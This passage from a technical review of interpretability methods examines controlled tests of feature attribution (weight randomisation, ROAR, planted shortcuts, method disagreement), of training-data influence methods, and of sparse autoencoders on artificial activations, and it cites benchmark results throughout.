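The remaining differences shrink to zero as ε does, if everything else stays the same. The second condition relaxes a standard one that is impractical to check because it covers every possible combination of entries. The relaxed condition covers only combinations that occur in the data, so it can be measured, and Nelson and colleagues add a term to the training loss that encourages it. In the plane, δ is 0.5 if only one concept is active at a time. If two are active, a pair of inputs can involve all three directions, whose sum is zero, so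 δ reaches 1 and the condition no longer rules anything out.

The original fourth condition was too weak for the proof. The researchers discovered this after the paper had been accepted for publication, while translating the argument into the proof checker Lean, and replaced the condition with the stronger one given here. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and dictionaries trained on real activations still differ from run to run.

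Nelson and colleagues say explicitly that meeting these conditions would not show that an autoencoder has found the true concepts. Agreement between runs is necessary, because two conflicting dictionaries cannot both be right, but every run could make the same mistake. For example, if concepts 1 and 2 usually occur together, every run might learn the same entry for their combination, and a model card could truthfully report that the entry appeared each time.

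## Controlled tests of feature attribution

Proofs about attribution methods cover whole classes of models, but they do not show whether the scores for one trained network are correct. Because nobody knows the right scores for such a network in advance, researchers build cases in which they know part of the answer. They scramble a network's parameters, remove the inputs that scored highest, or plant a cue in the training data and check whether the explanation includes it.

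### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They replaced its weights (the parameters that multiply its activations) with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input, and recomputed the saliency map after each stage. They also trained small networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared their saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

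Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which shows the broad regions of an image that raised the score for a class. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed. Its maps looked almost the same for the trained network and for one with entirely random weights. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using any model. A Guided Backprop map of a bird largely outlines the bird, so a viewer can easily mistake it for evidence that the network recognised the bird by those features.

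Integrated Gradients maps still showed the bird after several stages, but their rank correlation with the original map, with signs included, fell to zero almost at once. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a handwritten digit on a black background produces a digit-shaped map whatever the weights are. A model card that prints such a map in absolute values hides the signs, which responded most clearly to training. Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients as passing both checks, which is too generous for a map that people will judge by eye.

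Later work qualified these conclusions. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, on images, every method that leaves gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, responded to randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop passed because it highlighted that object and its maps differed from those of a random network. One likely reason it failed earlier is that a photograph with a single prominent object has little else for a map to highlight.

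Passing a weight-randomisation test is weak evidence that an attribution method explains a model correctly, since a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the weights of a new image model greatly changed its attribution maps, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test supports only the claim that the maps depend on the weights.

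### Removing the inputs that scored highest

If a ranking of pixels by importance is right, removing the top ones should weaken the prediction most. Deletion, a version of this test that takes little compute, blanks out pixels in order of their scores and records how fast the model's output falls. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order.

The standard objection is that a photograph with half its pixels blanked out is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because useful information is gone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.7% of ImageNet test images correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network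 trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, which suggests that most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar.

Hooker and colleagues tested attribution methods with ROAR (remove and retrain). They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by attribution score, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the modified images. They repeated the training five times for each setting. If an attribution method is good, the new network should have low accuracy.

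| Pixels removed first (90% in total) | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

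At this level, the three basic methods did worse than random choice on every dataset. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, in the last two rows, did far better. Both compute gradients on 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared gradients, while VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

The basic methods did poorly partly because of how the test used them. ROAR ranked pixels by signed score, so a pixel that counted strongly against the predicted class came last. Squaring the scores first, which ranks pixels by the magnitude of their scores regardless of sign, made all three basic methods slightly better than random. Hooker and colleagues also computed Integrated Gradients against a black image but replaced the removed pixels with the average colour, so the scores and the test represented missing pixels differently.

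Because of retraining, ROAR also tests a different network from the one that produced the scores. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal and a model returns *x*₁, interventional scores correctly give *x*₁ all the credit. But a model retrained without *x*₁ can use *x*₂ just as well, so the correct scores would fail the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information has been removed, which is why they test several levels of pixel removal.

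### A benchmark that rewards blur

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may have done well because they removed whole objects, rather than because they identified important pixels more accurately. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to do this, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. A network can often infer a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours, which it can't do when a whole object is missing.

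In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a workshop in 2026), Song, Cha and Seo tested how much the shape of the removed region alone affects accuracy under RemOve-And-Retrain (ROAR). On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random 50% of the pixels were removed, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. With 90% removed, accuracy was 62% and 5%, respectively. Neither procedure used any information about a model, so ROAR can produce very low accuracy without a good explanation of the model.

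They then blurred the maps of real attribution methods. Blurring works only on the finished map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads each local maximum improved it in 74. ROAD, a variant meant to reduce such distortions, had the same bias, with the two filters improving its results in 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons, respectively. These counts include some small improvements. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own method's maps made their ROAR results as good as those of the best methods in the comparison.

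Song and colleagues prove with a two-feature example that the problem also occurs outside image data. The label always equals the first feature. One explanation identifies whichever feature the model relies on, which is sometimes the second, while the other always identifies the first. The second explanation contains no information about the model, but it gets the better ROAR score because removing the first feature always removes the information needed to predict the label. ROAR therefore partly measures which inputs are useful for the task, regardless of how the original model used them.

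### Realistic replacement

Researchers can also answer the objection about strange inputs by keeping the original model and filling each gap with plausible content, for example from a model that generates images. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers must then also validate the model that fills the gaps.

Like retraining, replacing missing features with realistic values can fail to reveal that a model depends on a feature. In the model that returns *x*₁, a good filler would infer the missing *x*₁ from *x*₂ and restore its original value, so the output would not change. Drawing *x*₁ independently would reveal the dependence but bring back the unrealistic inputs. The test therefore requires the same choice between conditional and interventional versions as the scores do.

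*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that deletion and insertion rankings of attribution methods are highly sensitive to the choice among simpler replacements, such as a colour or blur, which can determine which method ranks first. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) compares replacements for a model that detects floods in radar images and identifies one cause, which is that pixels already matching the replacement do not change when deleted. Black pixels score zero against a black baseline for the same reason. Published deletion results should therefore state the replacement used, and a ranking that holds across several replacements is more trustworthy than one that holds for only one.

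### Planting a shortcut

In the atheism classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined with LIME, the word "Posting" was an accidental shortcut. Researchers can create such a cue deliberately, so they know beforehand what the explanation should show. Sarpong and Commey recommend a protocol for doing this that Bastings and colleagues developed for text classifiers. The researcher first adds a cue to the training texts, such as a word that appears only in one class. The researcher then confirms that the trained model uses the cue, for instance by adding the word to new texts and seeing whether the predictions switch. If it does, the researcher checks whether the attribution method ranks the word near the top.

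The confirmation step matters because a model may ignore a planted word if the rest of the text is enough to determine the label. Without that step, a low attribution score for that word could be either wrong or correct.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* applies the same logic to images containing two objects. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both succeeded on these images, so the test gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

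Planted cues give a firmer standard than human judgement. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a benchmark in which seven saliency methods all performed significantly worse than radiologists on chest X-rays. That result matters to anyone who wants to use saliency maps to locate disease, but it does not establish whether the maps are faithful to the model. If the model relied on a hospital's mark in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map would highlight the mark and compare badly with the radiologists' readings.

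Planted tests are limited by their simplicity. A method that finds one inserted word may still miss a bias spread over dozens of ordinary words, so the planted cue should resemble the problem the developer is worried about.

### When methods disagree

Developers often have no controlled test for their own model and compare several methods instead. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on COMPAS criminal-risk records, German credit applications, news sentences and photographs.

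| Data and model | Methods compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS records, neural network | All 15 pairs | Negative for multiple defendants in 10 of the pairs |
| News sentences, recurrent network | LIME with the others | 0.4–0.6 |
| News sentences, recurrent network | KernelSHAP with the others | 0.2–0.4 |
| Photographs split into patches | LIME with KernelSHAP | 0.90 |
| Photographs, single pixels | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

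Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data, which have 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. Sarpong and Commey say the study found a median rank correlation below 0.5, but Krishna and colleagues give no overall median, and a single figure would hide the range from about zero to 0.9.

In the tabular results, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This is probably because the first pair measures the effect per unit of a feature, while the second multiplies that effect by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline. The loan model shows the same split, with the gradient ranking debt first and Integrated Gradients ranking missed payments first.

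Sarpong and Commey make this their general reply to the study. Methods with different baselines or value functions compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". *GRANITE* (2026) builds a similar idea into its definition of disagreement, which covers only differences caused by how methods mask absent features or treat interactions between features. Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for separating a real conflict from a difference in settings:

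1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps reveal no mismatch.

Krishna and colleagues had largely dealt with the third step. They increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much, and for COMPAS they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets of the seven features. But many of their pairs would fail at the second step.

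The protocol's four steps, however, omit the path from the baseline to the input, which Sarpong and Commey list among the choices that methods must share before disagreement is informative. On the loan model, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can use the same output, the same baseline and exact arithmetic, and still attribute 0.26 and 0.21 of the drop to debt, respectively, because their paths differ. The second step should include the path.

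The reply explains why methods conflict but not which one a developer should publish. Of the 14 people in Krishna and colleagues' follow-up survey who had encountered disagreements between methods in their own work, seven chose by personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, and five described no way of choosing. Only two mentioned measuring fidelity. A developer who knows how readers will use the scores can resolve many of these disagreements by choosing a baseline and value function that suit that use.

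Attribution scores can also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that tree-based and linear models can have different attributions even when they make the same predictions. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* reports that the repeatability of medical saliency maps changed with the network's architecture. If a supplier replaces a model with one of another type, the old explanation entry needs redoing even if no decision changes.

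*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* warns that attribution methods can agree and still be wrong, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are faithful. People can also deliberately make some explanations misleading.

### SHAP scores for internal concepts

Attribution can also divide a prediction among concepts inside a network. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 entries to describe the model's activations on sentences from film reviews. They then trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell positive from negative reviews using the strength of each entry. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of gradient × input scored how much each entry contributed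 to a probe's output.

The test compared those scores with measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed raised the strength of one entry at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. They tested 116 entries that were active often enough and had a non-zero weight in the linear probe.

For the small neural probe, the attribution methods agreed with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, much more than they agreed with the measured effects. SHAP's correlation with the size of the effects was 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural one. Its correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

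Xie and Al-Moubayed ran 15 such tests. If each of 15 independent tests has a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one is better than even. After a standard correction for multiple tests, four of eight associations remained significant for the linear probe and two of seven for the neural one. The linear count is inflated because the three attribution methods give identical scores on a linear model, so their one success is counted three times. The other success came from the probe's raw weights, which predicted the direction of effects with a correlation of 0.41.

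In a further check with ten random draws of 20 entries, none of the 150 tests remained significant, but a draw of 20 is too small to detect a weak association reliably. For the linear probe, SHAP's correlation with effect size again averaged 0.26 over the ten draws. The evidence fits a weak link better than no link.

The design also does not establish why SHAP's scores match GPT-2's behaviour poorly. The scores explain a probe, whereas the interventions change GPT-2 itself. SHAP is exact for the linear probe, so the mismatch may mean that the probe reads information that GPT-2 uses differently or not at all. The result is therefore a stronger reason to avoid presenting an explanation of a probe as an explanation of the language model than it is to distrust SHAP.

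A second experiment used sentences with a known edit. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed entry above a randomly chosen other entry 79% of the time (guessing would give 50%). When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the figure was 52%, although GPT-2's preference still moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many entries slightly, so no single one stands out. An auditor may find no high-scoring concept even when something relevant has changed.

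SHAP scores averaged for each concept, which a developer might publish, tended to point the wrong way among the entries active in a given sentence. Their correlations with the direction of the measured effects were −0.31 and −0.44 for the two probes. Scores computed for the sentence itself did better, at 0.14 and 0.09, but these correlations are still too weak to predict what a concept does in a particular sentence. For the size of effects under the neural probe, the averages did better, with a correlation of 0.37 compared with 0.08 for the individual scores. All these results come from one small model, one layer and one task, and tests on larger models could turn out differently.

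## Controlled tests of training-instance influence

Nobody knows the true influence of each training example in a large network, so researchers test influence methods indirectly. They can retrain the model on random subsets of its data and check whether the method predicted the results. They can also check whether the method finds an example that the model is known to have learned something from, or whether its scores help with a practical task such as choosing training data. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, which explains much of the conflict in published results.

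### Why the tests can disagree

The linear datamodeling score measures how well influence scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. For example, the bank could retrain its loan model on five random subsets of past loans. For each subset, it would use the influence scores of the missing loans to predict the applicant's score, then compare that prediction with the retrained model's actual score.

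| Subset | Predicted score | Actual score | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.11 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.20 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 0.18 | 0.15 | 5 | 4 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the rank correlation for five subsets is 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8. Published tests use far more subsets and average the correlation over many test cases. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) puts the requirement at hundreds of retraining runs, which is too many for a large language model.

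The tests can conflict, as in the example of the chatbot that learned to recommend a pharmacist from 1,000 similar leaflets. Every chatbot retrained on a random half of the training data would still learn from about 500 leaflets, so it would give the same advice. A method that scored each leaflet near zero would predict this correctly but fail a test of finding the leaflets. Text search would find the leaflets but fail to predict the effect of retraining.

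Neither result would help much in choosing data for the next training run, because another such leaflet would not improve the chatbot. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that data may add little once the model has the ability it helped to form, and that other data may become useful later even if it has contributed little so far.

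### Early failures

Matlin and colleagues cite "Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) and work by Bae and colleagues for two weaknesses of influence functions. The scores are sensitive to the test case, and the approximation is inaccurate when the loss is not convex.

According to *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026), *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li et al., 2025) reported consistently poor results, which it attributed partly to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian. Li et al. also used a simpler method, often called RepSim, which compares the model's final-layer activations on each training text with those on the test case and ranks the texts by similarity.

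*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) summarises three other studies in which researchers tried to trace facts to the passages that state them. In 2022, Akyürek and co-authors fine-tuned a language model on facts it did not already know and found that BM25 beat TracIn at retrieving the supporting examples. In 2025, Chang and co-authors found that TrackStar, which compares compressed gradients after a curvature correction, also retrieved fewer supporting passages than BM25. Ruis and co-authors applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found supporting documents among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

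All three studies tested whether a method finds passages that state a fact, but not whether the model would still have known the fact without those passages.

### Predicting retrained models

MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training process, has the best results on the retraining test. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on examples of instructions and replies, then removed random sets of 1% of the examples and retrained. MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Its predictions were also about the right size, whereas the researchers had to rescale the other methods' predictions before plotting them against the actual losses.

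These results are for random deletions with the starting parameters and data order held fixed. Readers of a model card that lists the 20 most influential examples may instead want to know what would happen if the developer removed exactly those 20. Removing them would mostly push the prediction in the same direction, so the total change could be much larger than for a random set, and a linear estimate could be less accurate.

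Deng and colleagues, who measured the effect of leaving an example out of a single training step, also tested language models. For GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text, accounting for the AdamW optimiser raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate tested. For Llama 3.2-1B, a newer model with about a billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67. At a learning rate 12 times higher, the correlation for Llama was only 0.28, even after accounting for AdamW.

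The paper's summary reports gains of 10% to over 300%, but relative gains are not very informative when the starting point is close to zero. The largest gain in its results, 500%, raised a correlation from 0.015 to 0.09. The paper's formula for estimating the size of each example's error without retraining is more useful to a practitioner. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors.

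Deng and colleagues also used the scores to choose training data. Scoring examples by their effect a few steps ahead often worked at least as well as scoring them by their effect at the end of training. A shorter horizon leaves fewer steps over which errors can build up.

### Three practical tasks

DATE-LM, the benchmark from Jiao and colleagues, tests influence methods on data selection, the detection of unsafe examples and the tracing of facts.

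For data selection, they took a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters, trained it for 200 more steps on examples chosen by each method, and averaged its accuracy over seven standard tests. At the later of two starting points, random selection gave 49.8%. BM25 and gradient similarity both gave 50.3%, although gradient similarity needed 11 times as much computation as random selection. A classifier that rates how educational a text is gave 50.6%. These results use each method's best setting for how much randomness to mix into the selection, and some other settings did worse than random selection.

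They also selected data for fine-tuning Llama 3 8B. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, models trained on three random selections scored between 59.4% and 60.9%. LESS, which compares gradients after rescaling them as the optimiser would, gave 60.0%, no better than random selection. A weighted version of RepSim gave 62.4%.

Jiao and colleagues tested the detection of unsafe examples by hiding fewer than 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. With Llama 3.1 8B, RepSim scored 0.99 and LESS 0.63. When the ordinary data also included safe refusals of toxic requests, the scores fell to 0.59 and 0.37. The score for WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise harmful text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

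A developer who only wants to remove unsafe text should therefore use a classifier. The drop is weaker evidence that the influence scores are wrong, because a refusal of a toxic request may well affect how the model handles such requests, and the benchmark counts the refusal as a mistake whether or not it does. Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained the model, which made it safer.

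For fact tracing, names in the supporting texts were replaced with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the texts shared fewer words with the test cases. The table gives the share of supporting examples that each method ranked in its top 50.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| RepSim | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
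| Gradient similarity | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| LESS | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| EK-FAC | 0.47 | 0.49 | not run |

For the largest model, RepSim tied with gradient similarity and beat LESS, and the plain product of gradients scored 0.23, below BM25. Jiao and colleagues' conclusion that influence methods consistently beat the simpler ones is therefore too strong for that model.

### Changing one property of the corpus at a time

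These benchmarks differ in data, models and questions, so comparing them cannot show why BM25 wins on one and loses on another. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues published a benchmark that changes one property at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, so that the model could learn each fact only from the documents stating it.

In one task, each of 50 made-up functions returns a fixed made-up value. Between 1 and 50 documents teach each function, in formats such as tutorials and cheat sheets, and the test question's wording appears in none of them. A harder version adds an equal number of one-line distractors, which copy the question's format and give the same answer but name a different function. The other task teaches rules for sorting objects, such as sending a suitcase to one of two queues depending on whether it has a red strap.

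With one document per function, TRAK found the right document 88% of the time. With 50 documents per function, only 7% of its top 50 results were right. EK-FAC's accuracy fell from 70% to 45% over the same change. The distractors reduced TRAK's accuracy to almost zero, but this may partly reflect a problem with the test. A distractor that ends in the right answer and matches the question's format could really make the model more likely to give that answer, so counting it as an error may be a mistake.

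Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss function. If the model gives a word the probability *p*, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds are −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). When the model has learned a fact well enough to predict the key word with 99% probability, the usual loss shrinks that word's contribution to a hundredth. The rest of the document then drowns it out. The researchers switched to the log-odds and averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows the share of correct documents each method found, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact.

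| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| RepSim | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Gradient product | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Gradient product, both changes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| EK-FAC, both changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The influence function is derived using the gradient of the loss that training minimised. The new loss departs from that derivation, so its justification is that it works in tests. RepSim almost perfectly separated unsafe conversations from ordinary ones but was nearly useless here, which shows how much results depend on the task.

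Averaging over whole documents also caused problems in a study by Coalson et al., described by Matlin et al. The researchers used EK-FAC to look for the sources of toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model. Dropping the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. When the researchers instead penalised small clusters of high-scoring tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, with little loss of fluency.

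### Does text search beat gradient methods?

BM25 does better at finding documents that state a fact if the documents share distinctive words with the question. Its advantage disappeared when Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting texts.

The ranking can reverse when the test is whether the documents affected the model. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 300 million parameters on about 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that it had answered wrongly before fine-tuning and correctly afterwards. They used each method to pick 11,522 examples to remove, the number annotated as stating one of the 50 facts. For each method, they retrained the model without those examples and measured how far its accuracy on the 50 facts fell compared with retraining on all the data.

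| How the removed examples were chosen | Share of the fact-stating examples removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | 100% | 9 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| TRAK | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| Gradient product | 8% | 7 |
| Gradient product, log-odds | 17% | 22 |
| EK-FAC | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 |

Removing every example annotated as stating a fact lowered the model's accuracy by only 9 points. The model may have learned many of these facts in pretraining, with fine-tuning mainly teaching it how to answer. Consistent with this, removing the examples EK-FAC selected using the log-odds also lowered accuracy by 15 points on other facts of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces, and Yu and colleagues found that highly ranked examples included some that taught the general pattern of an answer.

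EK-FAC therefore beat BM25 on this test even before the change of loss. TRAK and the gradient product scored below BM25 before the change and above it afterward. The order of these three before the change is uncertain, because BM25's average comes from three retraining runs and has a standard error of 5 points.

In a model card, developers can use text search to show that particular training documents state a fact. They can also use a gradient method to support the claim that removing particular documents would change the model's answer, but only if they have checked this by retraining.

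### Removing a property before pretraining

Most of these tests use fine-tuned models, but in November 2026 Sindlinger and colleagues published a small-scale test that covers pretraining. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained second versions without the sentences that their filters identified as containing a chosen property. They tested the influence methods only on cases that the model trained on the full data got right and the model trained on the filtered data got wrong.

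Four of the properties were grammatical, such as the rule that allows "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore". At the largest scale, removing sentences with such constructions lowered the model's accuracy on them from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%.

To find the source of this knowledge, the researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten contained the property. The best results were 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 51% for "anymore" and similar words and for a rule about word order in questions, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, did best on all four.

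Many of the remaining sentences were related to the property. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". A test that counts only exact matches therefore understates how many relevant sentences a method finds.

Facts were harder to remove. The researchers deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, or only a less common half. The Wikipedia-trained model's accuracy fell by just 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, and only 261 of 3,221 facts were suitable for the influence test. At best, 26% of the top ten sentences for these facts mentioned both halves. With K-FAC, 66% mentioned only one.

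BM25 found reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on everything else. Its weaker result on facts is partly due to the test's design, because subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves BM25 matching only the word "France". When the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, BM25 improved substantially. This setting is also more realistic, since a developer explaining a chatbot's reply rarely has a matched wrong version to subtract. Without the wrong version, the influence methods did worse on reflexives and on words like "anymore".

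### Whether the methods agree with one another

Schoenegger and Roth (November 2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods drew on gradients, activations, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Methods agreed moderately on the ranking of training examples when they used the same source of information, but little when they used different sources. Agreement between methods using different sources depended more on the task than on the model.

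They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. Based on the results, they suggest that different kinds of method perform similarly in applications because the methods agree on the relative importance of documents, even though their full rankings differ. This explanation is weaker than it looks, because the predictor uses only the difference between the first method's two scores and so can do little more than follow or reverse that method's order. Its accuracy is therefore nearly equivalent to Kendall's rank correlation on a different scale. For example, agreement on 65% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of 0.3.

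Low agreement means that a published list of influential examples could have looked quite different if the developer had used another kind of method. It does not show which method is right, and some of these methods were not designed to estimate the effect of removing an example.

### Tracing an internal unit to its training data

*Mechanistic Data Attribution*, which Chen, Luo and Pan presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, connects training-instance influence with the study of a network's internals. It concerns the training origins of interpretable units inside language models, rather than those of a particular answer.

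The influence formula works for any quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters, so in the loan model it can be applied to the activation *h* instead of the final score. If the bank takes one training step on the repaid loan with a learning rate of 0.1 and updates the three parameters that determine *h*, the applicant's *h* falls from 1 to about 0.32. The repaid loan therefore has a large influence on the unit the bank might label "financial strain".

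Such a result could help an auditor who suspected that *h* tracked age, because the loans that shaped *h* most might be those of young borrowers. It would not show that the label is right. Matlin and colleagues argue that a claim about how data shapes a model's computation needs a separately validated account of the links between the data, the internal representation and the behaviour. A list of influential examples would supply only the link between the data and the representation.

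### From a small fine-tune to pretraining

A developer who has fine-tuned a small model can check an influence claim directly by removing the top-ranked examples and retraining. One run is not enough, because results can vary even when the training data stays the same. When Yu and colleagues retrained their model eight times without removing anything, its accuracy on the 50 facts varied from 80% to 92%. The developer also needs to retrain without a random set of the same size for comparison, and to test unrelated outputs in case removing the examples made the model worse in general.

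Even this check covers only the fine-tuning data. If the model had already learned a fact in pretraining, removing a fine-tuning example may have no effect, and the retraining test can't show where the fact came from. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing their facts, but a developer documenting a real model can't do that.

For pretraining data, even computing the influence scores can take too long. In the tests on the 4-billion-parameter model, the standard version of TRAK took about 0.54 hours on one graphics processor for every 1,000 short documents. At that rate, a billion documents would take about 60 years on one processor. Kachler and colleagues trained a small text encoder to imitate gradient scores, which cut the time to score 5,473 documents from 43 minutes with LESS to 7 seconds, after about 8 minutes of preparation. The encoder found 46% of the supporting examples,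 compared with 50% for LESS. But it does much worse on data unlike its training data, and it reproduces errors in the gradient scores it imitates.

Faster scoring would still leave the claim untested, because the test requires pretraining the model again. Developers can run the test on smaller models, and there is some evidence that the results carry over to larger ones. In the toxicity study by Coalson and co-authors, tokens chosen using the 160-million-parameter model also reduced toxicity in models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on the same corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues' largest corpus had 5.6 billion tokens, while large language models are trained on trillions. For a model trained on that much text, a developer can report which passages ranked highest among those searched, but cannot directly check whether the answer would have been different without them.

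## Controlled tests of internal concepts

Researchers don't have a list of the concepts a large language model uses, so they can't directly check whether a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is correct. They can instead build artificial activations from concepts they choose and check whether the autoencoder finds them. On a real model, they can test whether a trained dictionary performs better than one that had little chance to learn.

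### Artificial activations with known concepts

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues generated activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random concept directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active ones. These were the right numbers, which nobody working on a real model would know. A concept counted as recovered if some entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

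When all concepts were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. Three newer designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the concepts, with BatchTopK finding three out of 3,200. TopK's success shows that the activations held enough information to find the concepts, so missing information doesn't explain the other designs' failure.

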